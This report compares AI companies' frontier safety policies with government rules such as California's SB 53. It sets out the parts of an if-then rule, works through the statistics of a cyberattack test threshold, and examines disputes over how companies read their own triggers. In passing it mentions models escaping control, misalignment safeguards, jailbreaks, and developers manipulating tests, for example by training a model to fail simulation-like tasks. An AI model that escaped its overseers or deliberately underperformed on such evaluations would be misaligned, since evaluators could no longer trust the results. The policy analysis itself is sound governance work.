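# Enforceability of AI companies' safety policies compared with government regulation

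## What makes a safety commitment enforceable

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish policies on how they will handle the most serious dangers those systems might create. Governments have begun to regulate the same dangers, sometimes in nearly the same words. The difference is in what can happen to a company that does not comply. A commitment is enforceable if some identified person or body can get a court, an arbitrator or a regulator to compel the company to keep it, or to penalise the company for breaking it. Most company safety policies are not enforceable in this sense, and neither are parts of some laws.

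Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer more precisely as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

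Catastrophic risk means a risk of mass death or very large damage, and each law sets its own threshold. California's is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Job losses and biased decisions fall outside the definition, however serious they are.

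A frontier safety policy (a "frontier AI framework" in California law) is a developer's published document on how it tests for such risks and how it responds to the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve of these policies and credited the idea to METR, a research organisation that proposed it in 2023. Most of the policies centre on a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, called it an "if-then commitment", and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives its general form: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place.

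X is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability. OpenAI's policy, for instance, has a threshold for a model that gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. To find out whether a model has reached the threshold, the developer runs evaluations, which are tests meant to draw out everything the model can do. Y is a set of safeguards, such as tighter security for the model's weights (the numerical parameters, which are all a thief needs to run a copy), limits on who gets access, and filters against misuse. The rest of the document usually covers governance, meaning who decides, who checks and how the policy may change. All twelve policies had something on accountability, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight stated conditions for halting development.

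Company safety policies and government rules developed over the same period. Seven US companies made a first set of pledges to the White House in July 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first frontier safety policy on 19 September 2023, the earliest date in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The European Union's AI Act entered into force that year, and a code of practice for general-purpose models followed in 2025. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a less strict bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. Six companies signed a new White House pledge at the end of September 2026, and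 governments and companies endorsed a France-led declaration in November. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits begin in Illinois in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the emerging rules from late November 2026.

### Six questions

People call all of these "commitments" or "requirements". The following questions help show how enforceable each one is.

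1. Who owes the duty? A pledge signed by a parent company may leave the subsidiary that trains the model with no duty at all.
2. What exactly does it owe? A judge can find out whether a company ran a named test before release, but not whether it "took safety seriously".
3. Who may enforce it? Only California's Attorney General may sue for the civil penalty in SB 53, so a resident whom a breach has harmed cannot claim it.
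4. How would anyone notice a breach? If a team skips a test on a model that the company uses only in-house, outsiders depend on an employee, an auditor or a compulsory report.
5. Which court, arbitrator or regulator decides? A supply contract may send the dispute to a private arbitrator, whose ruling the public may never see.
6. What remedy follows? An order to withdraw the model and a fine that the company barely notices are both remedies.

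A commitment can do well on five of these criteria and still be hard to enforce because it fails the sixth. For example, even a willing enforcer can do little with a precise duty if nobody can detect a breach.

The test resembles an account of accountability from political theory. Mark Bovens held that accountability requires that outsiders can observe the conduct (information), that someone can make the actor justify it (debate), and that someone can impose consequences (judgment). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applied these conditions, among others, to six arrangements for governing AI. It rated the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as strong. The FDA reviews AI medical devices before sale and keeps a public database of adverse events, its advisory committees question the evidence, and it can recall a product or withdraw its authorisation. Rost described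 the voluntary commitments of frontier developers as the weakest institutional design in the sample. Rost notes that the ratings are one person's judgment, but the FDA's powers are a matter of record. Bovens's conditions assume a known actor with a known duty. Neither can safely be assumed for AI commitments, which is why the test includes its first two questions.

### Five kinds of instrument

The same commitment can produce different answers to the six questions, depending on the form it takes. A company can write "We will not release a model that crosses threshold X until safeguard Y is in place" into an internal policy, sign it as a public pledge or agree to it in a contract. A legislature can require the company to obey whatever policy it has published, or it can give a regulator the power to choose X and Y.

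| Instrument | Who owes it | What they owe | Who may enforce | How a breach comes to light | Who decides | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | The developer | Whatever the current text requires | Management or board | Staff, internal review | Management or board | Discipline, or a new policy |
| Public pledge | The signatories | Often general aims | Nobody, under the pledge itself | Press, researchers, the company's own reports | Public opinion | Lost reputation |
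| Contract | The parties | The agreed terms | The other party; sometimes a third-party beneficiary | Audit and notice clauses | Court or arbitrator | Damages or specific performance |
| Statute that enforces a company's own policy | Developers above a set size | What their own policies promise, plus reports | A public official, such as an attorney general | Compulsory reports, whistleblowers | Court | Civil penalty |
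| Regulator with its own standards | Developers within the law's scope | What the law or the regulator prescribes | The regulator | Demands for documents, inspections | Regulator, then courts | Fines, orders to change or withdraw a model |

In contract law, a third-party beneficiary is someone outside the contract who may sue to enforce it because the parties intended to benefit that person. Specific performance is a court order to do what was promised instead of paying compensation.

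The fourth and fifth rows both describe regulation, but under a statute of the fourth kind, the company still writes much of its own duty. A large developer in California that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but the Act does not require anyone to approve the change. A regulator with its own standards, as in the fifth row, can hold the company to a threshold it would rather not have.

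Instruments also mix these types. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies sign it as a way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A pledge with no enforcer of its own may still expose a company to liability under general law, for example if the pledge misleads customers.

### Binding, enforceable, effective

A duty is binding if the law recognises it as an obligation, enforceable if somebody can do something about a breach, and effective if it changes what the company does and, ideally, lowers the risk. People often use these three words interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about AI commitments.

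SB 53 gives smaller frontier developers binding duties with no obvious enforcer. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report with each new model and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But the civil penalty clause, in the text that AGORA reproduces, covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that ignores these duties faces no civil penalty under that clause, though another California law might provide a remedy.

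A company may also keep a safety promise that no one can enforce. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards under its own policy, aimed mainly at people with modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons. The policy gave no outsider the right to make it do so. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) argues that Anthropic's models became harder to "jailbreak" (trick into giving forbidden help) than they would have been without something like the policy. Karnofsky's explanation is that once leadership had publicly declared the goal, decisions in any department that endangered it met resistance, and falling short would have been embarrassing. He worked on the policy at Anthropic, so he is not a neutral source, and he is unsure whether the goal deserved all the effort it got.

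The same pressure can also work against safety. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have implied a pause or slowdown, and Karnofsky reports feeling enormous pressure to find that it had not, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Reputation also protects a promise only while changing it would do the company more harm than keeping it. Many readers thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version widened this exception to let the company also lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The February 2026 version dropped the pause commitment altogether.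 They think this was more honest than keeping a promise the company would not have followed. That may be right, but people who had relied on the promise could no longer do so.

There is little evidence beyond this one company. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found few external assessments of whether developers follow their policies and no standardised external audits. They also cite a study which found that earlier pledges had been fulfilled unevenly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria and found that some providers appeared to have weakened their commitments without explanation. It could not establish from the documents whether companies followed them, and a company with weaker public commitments may have stronger internal practices.

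A safety commitment can be enforceable and still have little effect. An attorney general who enforces a company's own policy can only hold the company to what the policy requires, which may be almost nothing.

### A stage on the way to law?

The main argument for voluntary commitments, despite their fragility, is that they let companies and governments try out rules before anyone makes them compulsory. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, that it is hard to regulate a danger in advance because a legislature has to guess which measures work and what they cost, and a wrong guess can last. He cites the US law on environmental review, which has held up clean-energy projects for years, as a cautionary example. He prefers the path taken in aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through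 their industry associations and regulators later built formal rules on them. Common practice can also matter before any statute exists, because courts look to it when they decide whether a company took reasonable care.

Part of this has already happened for AI safety policies. In the opening findings of SB 53, the legislature said that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough, so reporting had to become mandatory. This is nearly identical to the trial-stage argument. Anthropic (2026) also claims some credit for the principles behind New York's law and the EU code. It has an interest in saying so, but both clearly resemble the developers' frameworks.

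The main argument on the other side, which Wildeford also takes seriously, is that voluntary commitments delay the laws they are supposed to prepare for. They give governments an excuse not to act, and companies remain free to abandon them. In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but by early 2025 it had removed the promise, citing competition. A company that keeps a restrictive promise while its rivals do not can fall behind them. Aviation also had decades to learn from its accidents, whereas AI capabilities change within a couple of years, and the worst AI accident might leave nobody able to learn from it.

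The US federal record fits the complaint. More than three years after the first White House pledges, the administration again chose a pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports it as a sign that the country will stick to self-regulation. Several bipartisan bills would impose mandatory duties, but Tam notes that none has become law. Some supporters may not want the pledge to lead to law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards a standard of self-regulation. By contrast, the Canadian law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau said of the November declaration, in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, that he had nothing against its content but that it would never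 work without regulators to follow up.

It is much harder to show that the pledges caused the delay. Anthropic blames a political climate that puts competitiveness and growth first, and in that climate Congress might have passed nothing even if no company had promised anything. California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53 is also inconclusive. It could be evidence that company practice made a law possible, or that it let the state settle for a weaker one.

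The evidence is clearer on which promises become law. Karnofsky, who had hoped that company practice would become a floor for regulation, now observes that the laws require companies to have a policy but come nowhere close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. In his experience, policymakers find it far easier to require what developers already do. If so, testing commitments as company policy before making them law works best for the easy ones and worst for the demanding ones, which companies also have the most reason to drop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to have reached a similar view of what companies can do alone. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on 30 November 2026 he published an outline for legislation that would let government block models that fail independent safety tests.

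## Writing a catastrophe-risk rule that can be carried out

"Developers of dangerous models should need a licence" is a policy idea. To turn it into an implementable policy, one that an official or a compliance team can apply without having to fill in gaps, somebody must decide which models count as dangerous, which office issues the licence, what an applicant has to prove, and what happens to a company that trains a dangerous model without a licence.

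### Are implementable policies scarce?

Some people who have lobbied for AI safety laws say that very few policies of this kind exist. They say the field has many researchers who propose ideas but few people who turn those ideas into bills, contract clauses or treaty texts. In their view, legislators are too busy to do that work, so they take up other proposals that are ready. A related complaint is that people who gained some influence in government found that the safety community had few specific requests for them.

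The complaint has some merit, because drafting a rule requires choices that a research paper can leave open. A rule requiring AI developers to carry insurance has to specify the minimum cover, the deductible, the excluded harms and what happens if a huge claim bankrupts the insurer. A rule creating a federal safety office has to place it in a department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology is not a regulator, so although it seems a natural home, the drafter has to change the institute's role or put the office elsewhere.

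There should be more proposals than drafted rules, because many proposals look worse on inspection. Compulsory insurance, for instance, might make developers less careful if someone else pays for the damage. But this justifies the gap only if somebody is sorting the good proposals from the bad and drafting the good ones.

Many ideas for regulation already exist. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, has a part on prescriptive work, including proposals to use existing legal powers and to create new institutions. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) lists 15 regulatory goals and finds that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more to meet them.

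The licensing entry in another catalogue, *The AI regulator's toolbox*, is too general to use as a rule. It suggests that licensing would probably cover only the largest or most capable models, above a threshold that would need updating over time. It also warns that licences could concentrate the market, make regulators overconfident and help firms use their licensed status to sell harmful unregulated products. This helps someone choosing between policies, but an official issuing licences would still need to know the threshold.

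A drafter can copy definitions, reporting deadlines and penalty clauses from the new state laws and the EU's AI Act. But California's law doesn't set a level of dangerous capability at which a developer must stop, because the state leaves that to each company's own framework.

There is no agreed number for a catastrophe-risk threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) combined a survey of 166 experts with a public consultation in late 2024. Its starting point was that thresholds already play a key part in AI laws and risk-management standards, but it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

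Few bodies can both measure a dangerous capability and punish a company for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs some of the most demanding tests of frontier models, but it is not a regulator. California's Attorney General can sue a developer but does not run a testing laboratory. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having both powers.

Advocates may also be scarce, though money is becoming less of an obstacle. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects newly rich employees of AI companies to start spending on policy within a year. He thinks the only groups ready to use the money are the few that already have advocacy organisations, reputable political action committees and people working in Congress.

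None of this helps unless someone in power wants a rule. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* describes how the "AI Safety Summit" of 2023 became the "AI Action Summit" by early 2025, where the US vice president said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Interest has partly returned, as the pledges and declarations of late 2026 show. A ready draft matters most while governments are interested, because that interest may not last long.

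So the shortage is real, but it is more specific than a lack of policies. Measured triggers are scarcest, along with bodies that have both the skill and the authority to apply them.

### What one expert panel thought could work

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), of the US research institute RAND, tried to find out which kinds of measure are worth drafting. Their report, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, describes a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and members can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, 24 US experts in AI technology and policy judged how far each of 11 categories of legal and policy measures could push developers to make a catastrophe less likely.

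The panel was not optimistic about any of the categories. It rated incentives to find and disclose risks highest, along with voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors received the lowest ratings. Most categories ended with an uncertain rating for both desirability and feasibility, which could mean either that the experts disagreed or that they had middling views. By the last round, they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. They thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues conclude that decision-makers may do better with steps that need no federal involvement, such as structured disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers who look for flaws in a company's models.

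A measure can score badly because it would not work, because it would do harm or because no legislature would pass it, so this ranking does not show that voluntary standards reduce risk more than compulsory ones. Each of these problems calls for a different response. The panel was small and entirely American, and it finished its work before California passed SB 53. Its forecast about Congress has held up so far. Its low opinion of mandatory audits looks less secure now that Illinois has passed a law requiring them, although the study expected states to act before the federal government.

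Drafters should write text that can start as a company policy, a contract term or a state law and later move into federal law without a rewrite. The if-then form suits this well.

### The parts of an if-then rule

The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published a primer in 2024 that works through one if-then commitment in detail. The commitment applies if a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons well enough to give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging one. The developer could then deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevented even a determined person from getting such advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that could not meet these conditions would neither deploy nor keep the model until it could.

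The first condition is worthless without the second, because anyone who holds a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

The attraction is partly political, because people who expect the dangerous capability within a year and people who think it will never arrive can accept the same text. The second group thinks the rule will require little more than some testing. But both groups still have to agree on the text's seven parts: a trigger, a test, an actor, an action, a deadline, a checker and any exceptions.

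The trigger is the ability that people fear, but the test is usually a stand-in that someone can run. The ideal test for the weapons example would give novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to build and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group who had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, but the Carnegie Endowment describes several cheaper substitutes. Participants could attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless substance. A human expert could play the part of a future model in a chat with novices, which would show where expert help matters most and supply material for automated tests. The cheapest and most common approach is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

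Quick tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails is probably not dangerous, while a model that passes may or may not be. A failure counts only if the testers tried hard to get the best out of the model, because different prompts, further training or better tools can reveal an ability that a less thorough test missed. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it has memorised similar problems. A sensible rule therefore leaves a buffer by requiring action when results suggest that the model is near the trigger, without waiting for proof that it has reached it.

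The actor has to be a legal entity that controls the model, and the rule should name the officer who signs off on the result. Otherwise, each team can assume that another was responsible.

Early company policies show how much the wording of the required action matters. OpenAI's first framework stated that only models with a risk score of "medium" or below, after safeguards, could be deployed. An outsider who knew the score could tell whether the company had complied. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework also had thresholds, but it let the company decide case by case which safeguards each one required. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause or "implement additional protocols". Because the company could do either, it is very hard to say what would count as a breach.

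A rule needs deadlines for testing as well as for the response. The first version of Anthropic's policy required new evaluations at every fourfold increase in the computing power used for training, so that a model could not get far past a threshold unnoticed. A rule that only requires a test "before release" gives no protection against theft or misuse during training. It also lets a company test just before release, when its staff want the model to pass.

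The checker should be someone who loses nothing if the model fails the check. For safeguards, the Carnegie Endowment suggests a red team, perhaps from outside the company, which is a group that tries to make the model misbehave. The team would approve the safeguards only if it had tried to break them and failed.

Exceptions are easy to overlook and can undo the rest of the rule. A clause that lets a company proceed in an emergency, or when a competitor is ahead, may be reasonable, but if the company alone decides when the clause applies, it can set the rule aside whenever it wants. A usable exception needs approval from a named outsider, an expiry date and a publication requirement.

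### What the thresholds fail to measure

A rule can have all seven parts and still measure the wrong thing. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, treats the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measuring instrument. The policy used test results and other indicators to estimate the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly, and sorted models into safety levels based on that estimate. Social scientists expect such an instrument to measure what it claims to measure (validity) and to give the same answer when different people use it (reliability). Kasirzadeh finds six problems, and developments since 2024 have eased some of them.

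Two of the problems come from the policy's definition of a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without it. The word "directly" excludes cases in which a model is one important cause among several, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks that bring down infrastructure in several countries during a conflict. California's definition is better here because it requires only that a model would "materially contribute" to the harm. The other problem is that the definition covers only one model at a time. An attacker could combine several models, each harmless by itself, or the damage could build up gradually from many systems. This problem largely remains, since California's law still requires a single incident and company tests still mostly measure what one model can do.

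The numbers in the definition are also a problem. Anthropic's examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Kasirzadeh objects that no clear argument supported these figures over others. A company could argue for a higher figure to put its model in a lower class. California has since set its own numbers, which makes its law easier to apply. But its $1 billion threshold for property damage is at most a hundredth of Anthropic's figure, which suggests that there is still no clear justification for choosing one number over another.

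The highest safety levels were also undefined in 2023, so the strictest duties were promises to write requirements later. Companies have written more since then, but two careful evaluators could still disagree about the meaning of a phrase like "meaningful help" in OpenAI's threshold.

Better tests reduce the risk that red-teaming misses dangerous behaviour, but they cannot remove it, because a team may lack the skill or imagination of a real attacker and cannot try every input. Simulated attacks with a definite end point, such as AISI's, improve reliability because they produce a count that someone else can reproduce. However, a more precise count does not help establish validity, which depends on whether success in a simulation predicts harm outside it.

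The last problem is holding developers accountable for false negatives, where they put a dangerous model in too low a class. In 2024, a developer that did this broke only its own policy. California's civil penalty and the audits due in Illinois are much more useful against a company that skips its tests than against one that faithfully runs a weak test and gets a reassuring result. Kasirzadeh suggests tying a developer's financial obligations to how accurately it classifies its models, which would also cover companies that run weak tests.

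### A worked example

At Seoul in 2024, companies made a promise similar to "we will not deploy a model whose risks cannot be mitigated". This wording lets the company decide what the risks are, what counts as mitigation and when mitigation has failed. A company would be unlikely to break such a promise by accident, and a deliberate breach would be hard to prove.

AISI has a test that could replace some of this discretion, at least for cyberattacks. The test is a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, and a run counts as a success if the model completes every step. Two of AISI's results from 2026 were 3 successes in 10 runs and 6 successes in 10. If a rule applied to any model that succeeds at least half the time, ten runs would be too few to establish that a model with the first result is below the threshold or that a model with the second is above it.

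Ten runs cannot support either conclusion. A fair coin, with a true rate of 50%, gives 3 or fewer heads in 10 tosses about 17% of the time and 6 or more about 38% of the time. The standard way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) method finds the upper end by raising the assumed rate until a result at least as low as the observed one would have only a 2.5% chance. It finds the lower end by reducing the assumed rate until a result at least as high would have the same chance.

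| Successes | Exact 95% interval | Position relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Unsettled |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | Unsettled |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% | Below |
| 39 of 100 | 29% to 49% | Below |
| 60 of 100 | 49.7% to 69.7% | Unsettled, narrowly |
| 61 of 100 | 51% to 71% | Above |

With ten runs, only 0, 1, 9 or 10 successes would put the whole interval on one side of 50%. The rule therefore needs a default for 2 to 8 successes, and that default can matter more than the threshold. Both of AISI's results trigger the rule if a model counts as dangerous unless the test shows that its success rate is below 50%, but neither does if a model counts as safe unless the test shows that its rate is above 50%. Two companies acting in good faith could publish the same threshold, get the same result on the same test and reach opposite decisions.

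More runs shrink the undecided zone but do not eliminate it. A hundred runs is reasonable for a 50% threshold, since the margin is then about ten percentage points either way. For a risk of this size, the remaining doubt should count against the developer, so the rule should treat the model as having reached the threshold unless the whole interval lies below 50%. This means that 40 or more successes in 100 runs trigger the rule. The text can state just those two numbers, so nobody who applies it needs to know statistics.

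Under this version, a model with a true success rate of 50% would avoid triggering the rule less than 2% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 30% would trigger it by chance about 2% of the time. A model with a true rate of 40% would trigger it slightly more than half the time, even though that rate is below the threshold. Fewer runs make false triggers more common. With 50 runs, similar protection would require the developer to show 17 or fewer successes, and a model with a true rate of 30% would trigger the rule about 22% of the time. A developer that dislikes those odds can pay for more runs, so the rule rightly encourages more testing.

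The tester can end the hundred runs early at the 40th success or the 61st failure, because the remaining runs can't change the outcome. The rule should allow no other early stopping, because a developer could otherwise halt the test while the results were in its favor.

The rest of the rule might look like this. The periods are illustrative, and a drafter could reasonably choose others.

| Part | Text |
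|---|---|
| Trigger | The model can complete a network attack without human help in at least half of its attempts. |
| Test | 100 runs of the 32-step simulation, with refusals and misuse filters switched off and with tools and computing budget fixed in advance. 40 or more successes count as reaching the trigger. |
| Actor | The company that trained the model and every affiliate that offers it. The chief executive signs the result. |
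| Action | Nobody outside the company gets access until outside testers, trying to defeat the safeguards, achieve no success in 100 further runs, and an auditor confirms that the weights are secured to a named standard. |
| Deadline | The checker has the results 30 days before release. The company repeats the test after each fourfold increase in training compute, and at least every six months. |
| Checker | An outside body whose fee does not depend on the result. It runs the test itself and publishes the count. |
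| Exception | Only a named outside authority may grant one, in writing, for at most 30 days, with published reasons. |

The test has to run with safeguards off because a refusal would otherwise look like inability. Requiring no success in 100 runs with safeguards on is strict, but passing doesn't prove that the safeguards always work. Passing rules out, at the same level of confidence, a success rate above about 3.6% for testers of that skill.

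The choice of 50% is more questionable than the arithmetic. Attackers can try again, so a model that succeeds 30% of the time would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would have a 65% chance over ten. If failed attacks take few resources and are hard to trace, a much lower threshold makes sense. But if the simulation has no defenders watching the network, its results overstate the danger to a well-guarded company. More runs won't settle either point, so the drafter has to decide them with help from people who defend real networks.

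This rule also covers far less than the promise it replaces. It doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control, which need their own tests. And if it were only an internal policy, there would still be no one outside the company to enforce it.

### Precise rules or broad standards

Lawyers would call the text in the table a rule and the original promise a standard. A rule specifies most of what it requires before anyone acts, while a standard, such as "reasonable care" or "adequate mitigation", leaves much of that to whoever applies it to the facts.

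A precise rule makes a breach easier to see and leaves less room for pressure inside the company. The pressure Karnofsky felt at Anthropic concerned a judgement that people had to make. People are harder to pressure when the rule only requires them to count to 40.

Manipulating the test is easier. A developer could give the model poor tools, train it to fail at tasks that look like the simulation, or sell two specialised models that can each do half of the attack. It could also repeat the test until it got lucky. A model with a true rate of 50% has less than a 2% chance of passing a single test, but about a 16% chance of passing at least once in ten tries, so the rule has to count every completed test. A drafter can close each of these gaps once it is discovered, but each fix will make the rule longer.

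Precise rules also go out of date. Once every new model completes the simulation in nearly every run, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and if defenders improve as well, it may start to restrict models that pose little danger. Computing thresholds such as California's could instead miss dangerous models, because better training methods could produce an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. Kasirzadeh, who wants company frameworks to become part of regulation, warns that overly rigid rules could quickly become obsolete.

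A broad standard, unlike a precise rule, covers dangers nobody thought to test for, and a developer can't satisfy it with a technicality. How well it works depends almost entirely on who applies it. If the company does, management will interpret it to suit its needs at the time. Courts can give a vague phrase a firm meaning over many cases, as they have with careless driving, but catastrophes are rare, and a court usually sees one only after the damage is done. An expert regulator with access to the models could apply a standard before release, but few such regulators exist, which is a good reason to prefer precise rules for now, even flawed ones.

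The test in the table could also be a minimum, combined with a general duty not to release a model if the developer knows of a serious danger that the test missed. Because the general duty can only add to the developer's obligations, a lenient reading of it does less harm. A named body could revise the test and the numbers every year, with the old ones remaining in force until the new ones take effect, so that a delayed revision doesn't leave developers without a rule.

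Some legislators will still feel they know too little to choose a threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that setting too high a standard of evidence before regulating can lead governments to neglect some risks, and it favours policies that seek out evidence. A law could therefore require the 100 runs and publication of the count but attach no consequence to the result. After a year or two, the legislature would have the data to choose a threshold.

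## Reading a company's own safety policy

The parts of an if-then rule also serve as a checklist for reading a company's published policy. If a part is missing or vague, the company can decide it for itself. A reader first has to find the right document, because Anthropic and OpenAI each have two.

People usually discuss Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), but just before SB 53 took effect, the company also published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls the framework much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher draws on the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to company policies and alleged breaches of them. OpenAI (2026) followed on 28 May with a Frontier Governance Framework for California's law and the EU code, and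 kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. A company may therefore break a promise in its fuller policy without breaching the document it wrote for the law.

### What the verbs commit the company to

"Will" is stronger than "aim to" or "may consider", but wording elsewhere in a policy can weaken it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, has a table of capability thresholds. Next to each threshold are Anthropic's own plans and its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. For example, once AI can automate or dramatically speed up research, Anthropic "will" complete ambitious security projects and keep logs of all critical AI development work. According to a footnote, however, the column of Anthropic's plans only summarises commitments made elsewhere,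 including in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments".

Anthropic's firmest promises are about reporting. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. It will say when it has redacted a report, and it will show the full text to at least 200 employees. Outsiders can easily check whether the reports are published, and employees can check whether the full text is shared. Anthropic also promises that, for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, it will keep protections at least as strong as its present ones.

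Anthropic commits less firmly to most of the other safeguards. It promises either to follow the practices described in a Risk Report or to track and report any differences. It could therefore drop a safeguard, report the change, and still keep its promise, though the policy also calls for "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk.

A strong verb also means little if the policy sets no standard for what it promises. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability. A "High" rating calls for safeguards before release, and a "Critical" rating also calls for them during development. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch considers this version clearly better than the first, but objects that it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Without that standard, almost any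 safeguard might satisfy the commitment.

### Who decides that the trigger is met

Some of the disputes that Gallagher describes turned on the meaning of a trigger, and the company settled each one itself.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with a High rating for cybersecurity. Critics thought the rating should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI answered that its policy's wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, saw no ambiguity.

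Google's Frontier Safety Framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Most people would call that a material increase. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so its existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further tests, which confirmed the launch was safe. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. Google may have run every test its framework required, but the spokesperson's statements were the only evidence outsiders had.

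A company can avoid even a numerical limit if it decides which models the limit covers. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Anthropic's trigger for automated research and development (R&D) is the most elaborate. The first way to meet it is if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is if AI progress reaches twice the pace that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. For the second, automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must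 look likely. But the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The officer also rules on what the policy means.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them, but a slowdown in other sources of progress keeps the overall pace constant. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and the revision fits that aim. But Anthropic also applies the threshold, and it made these revisions while its own models were getting close to meeting it.

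### Clauses about competitors

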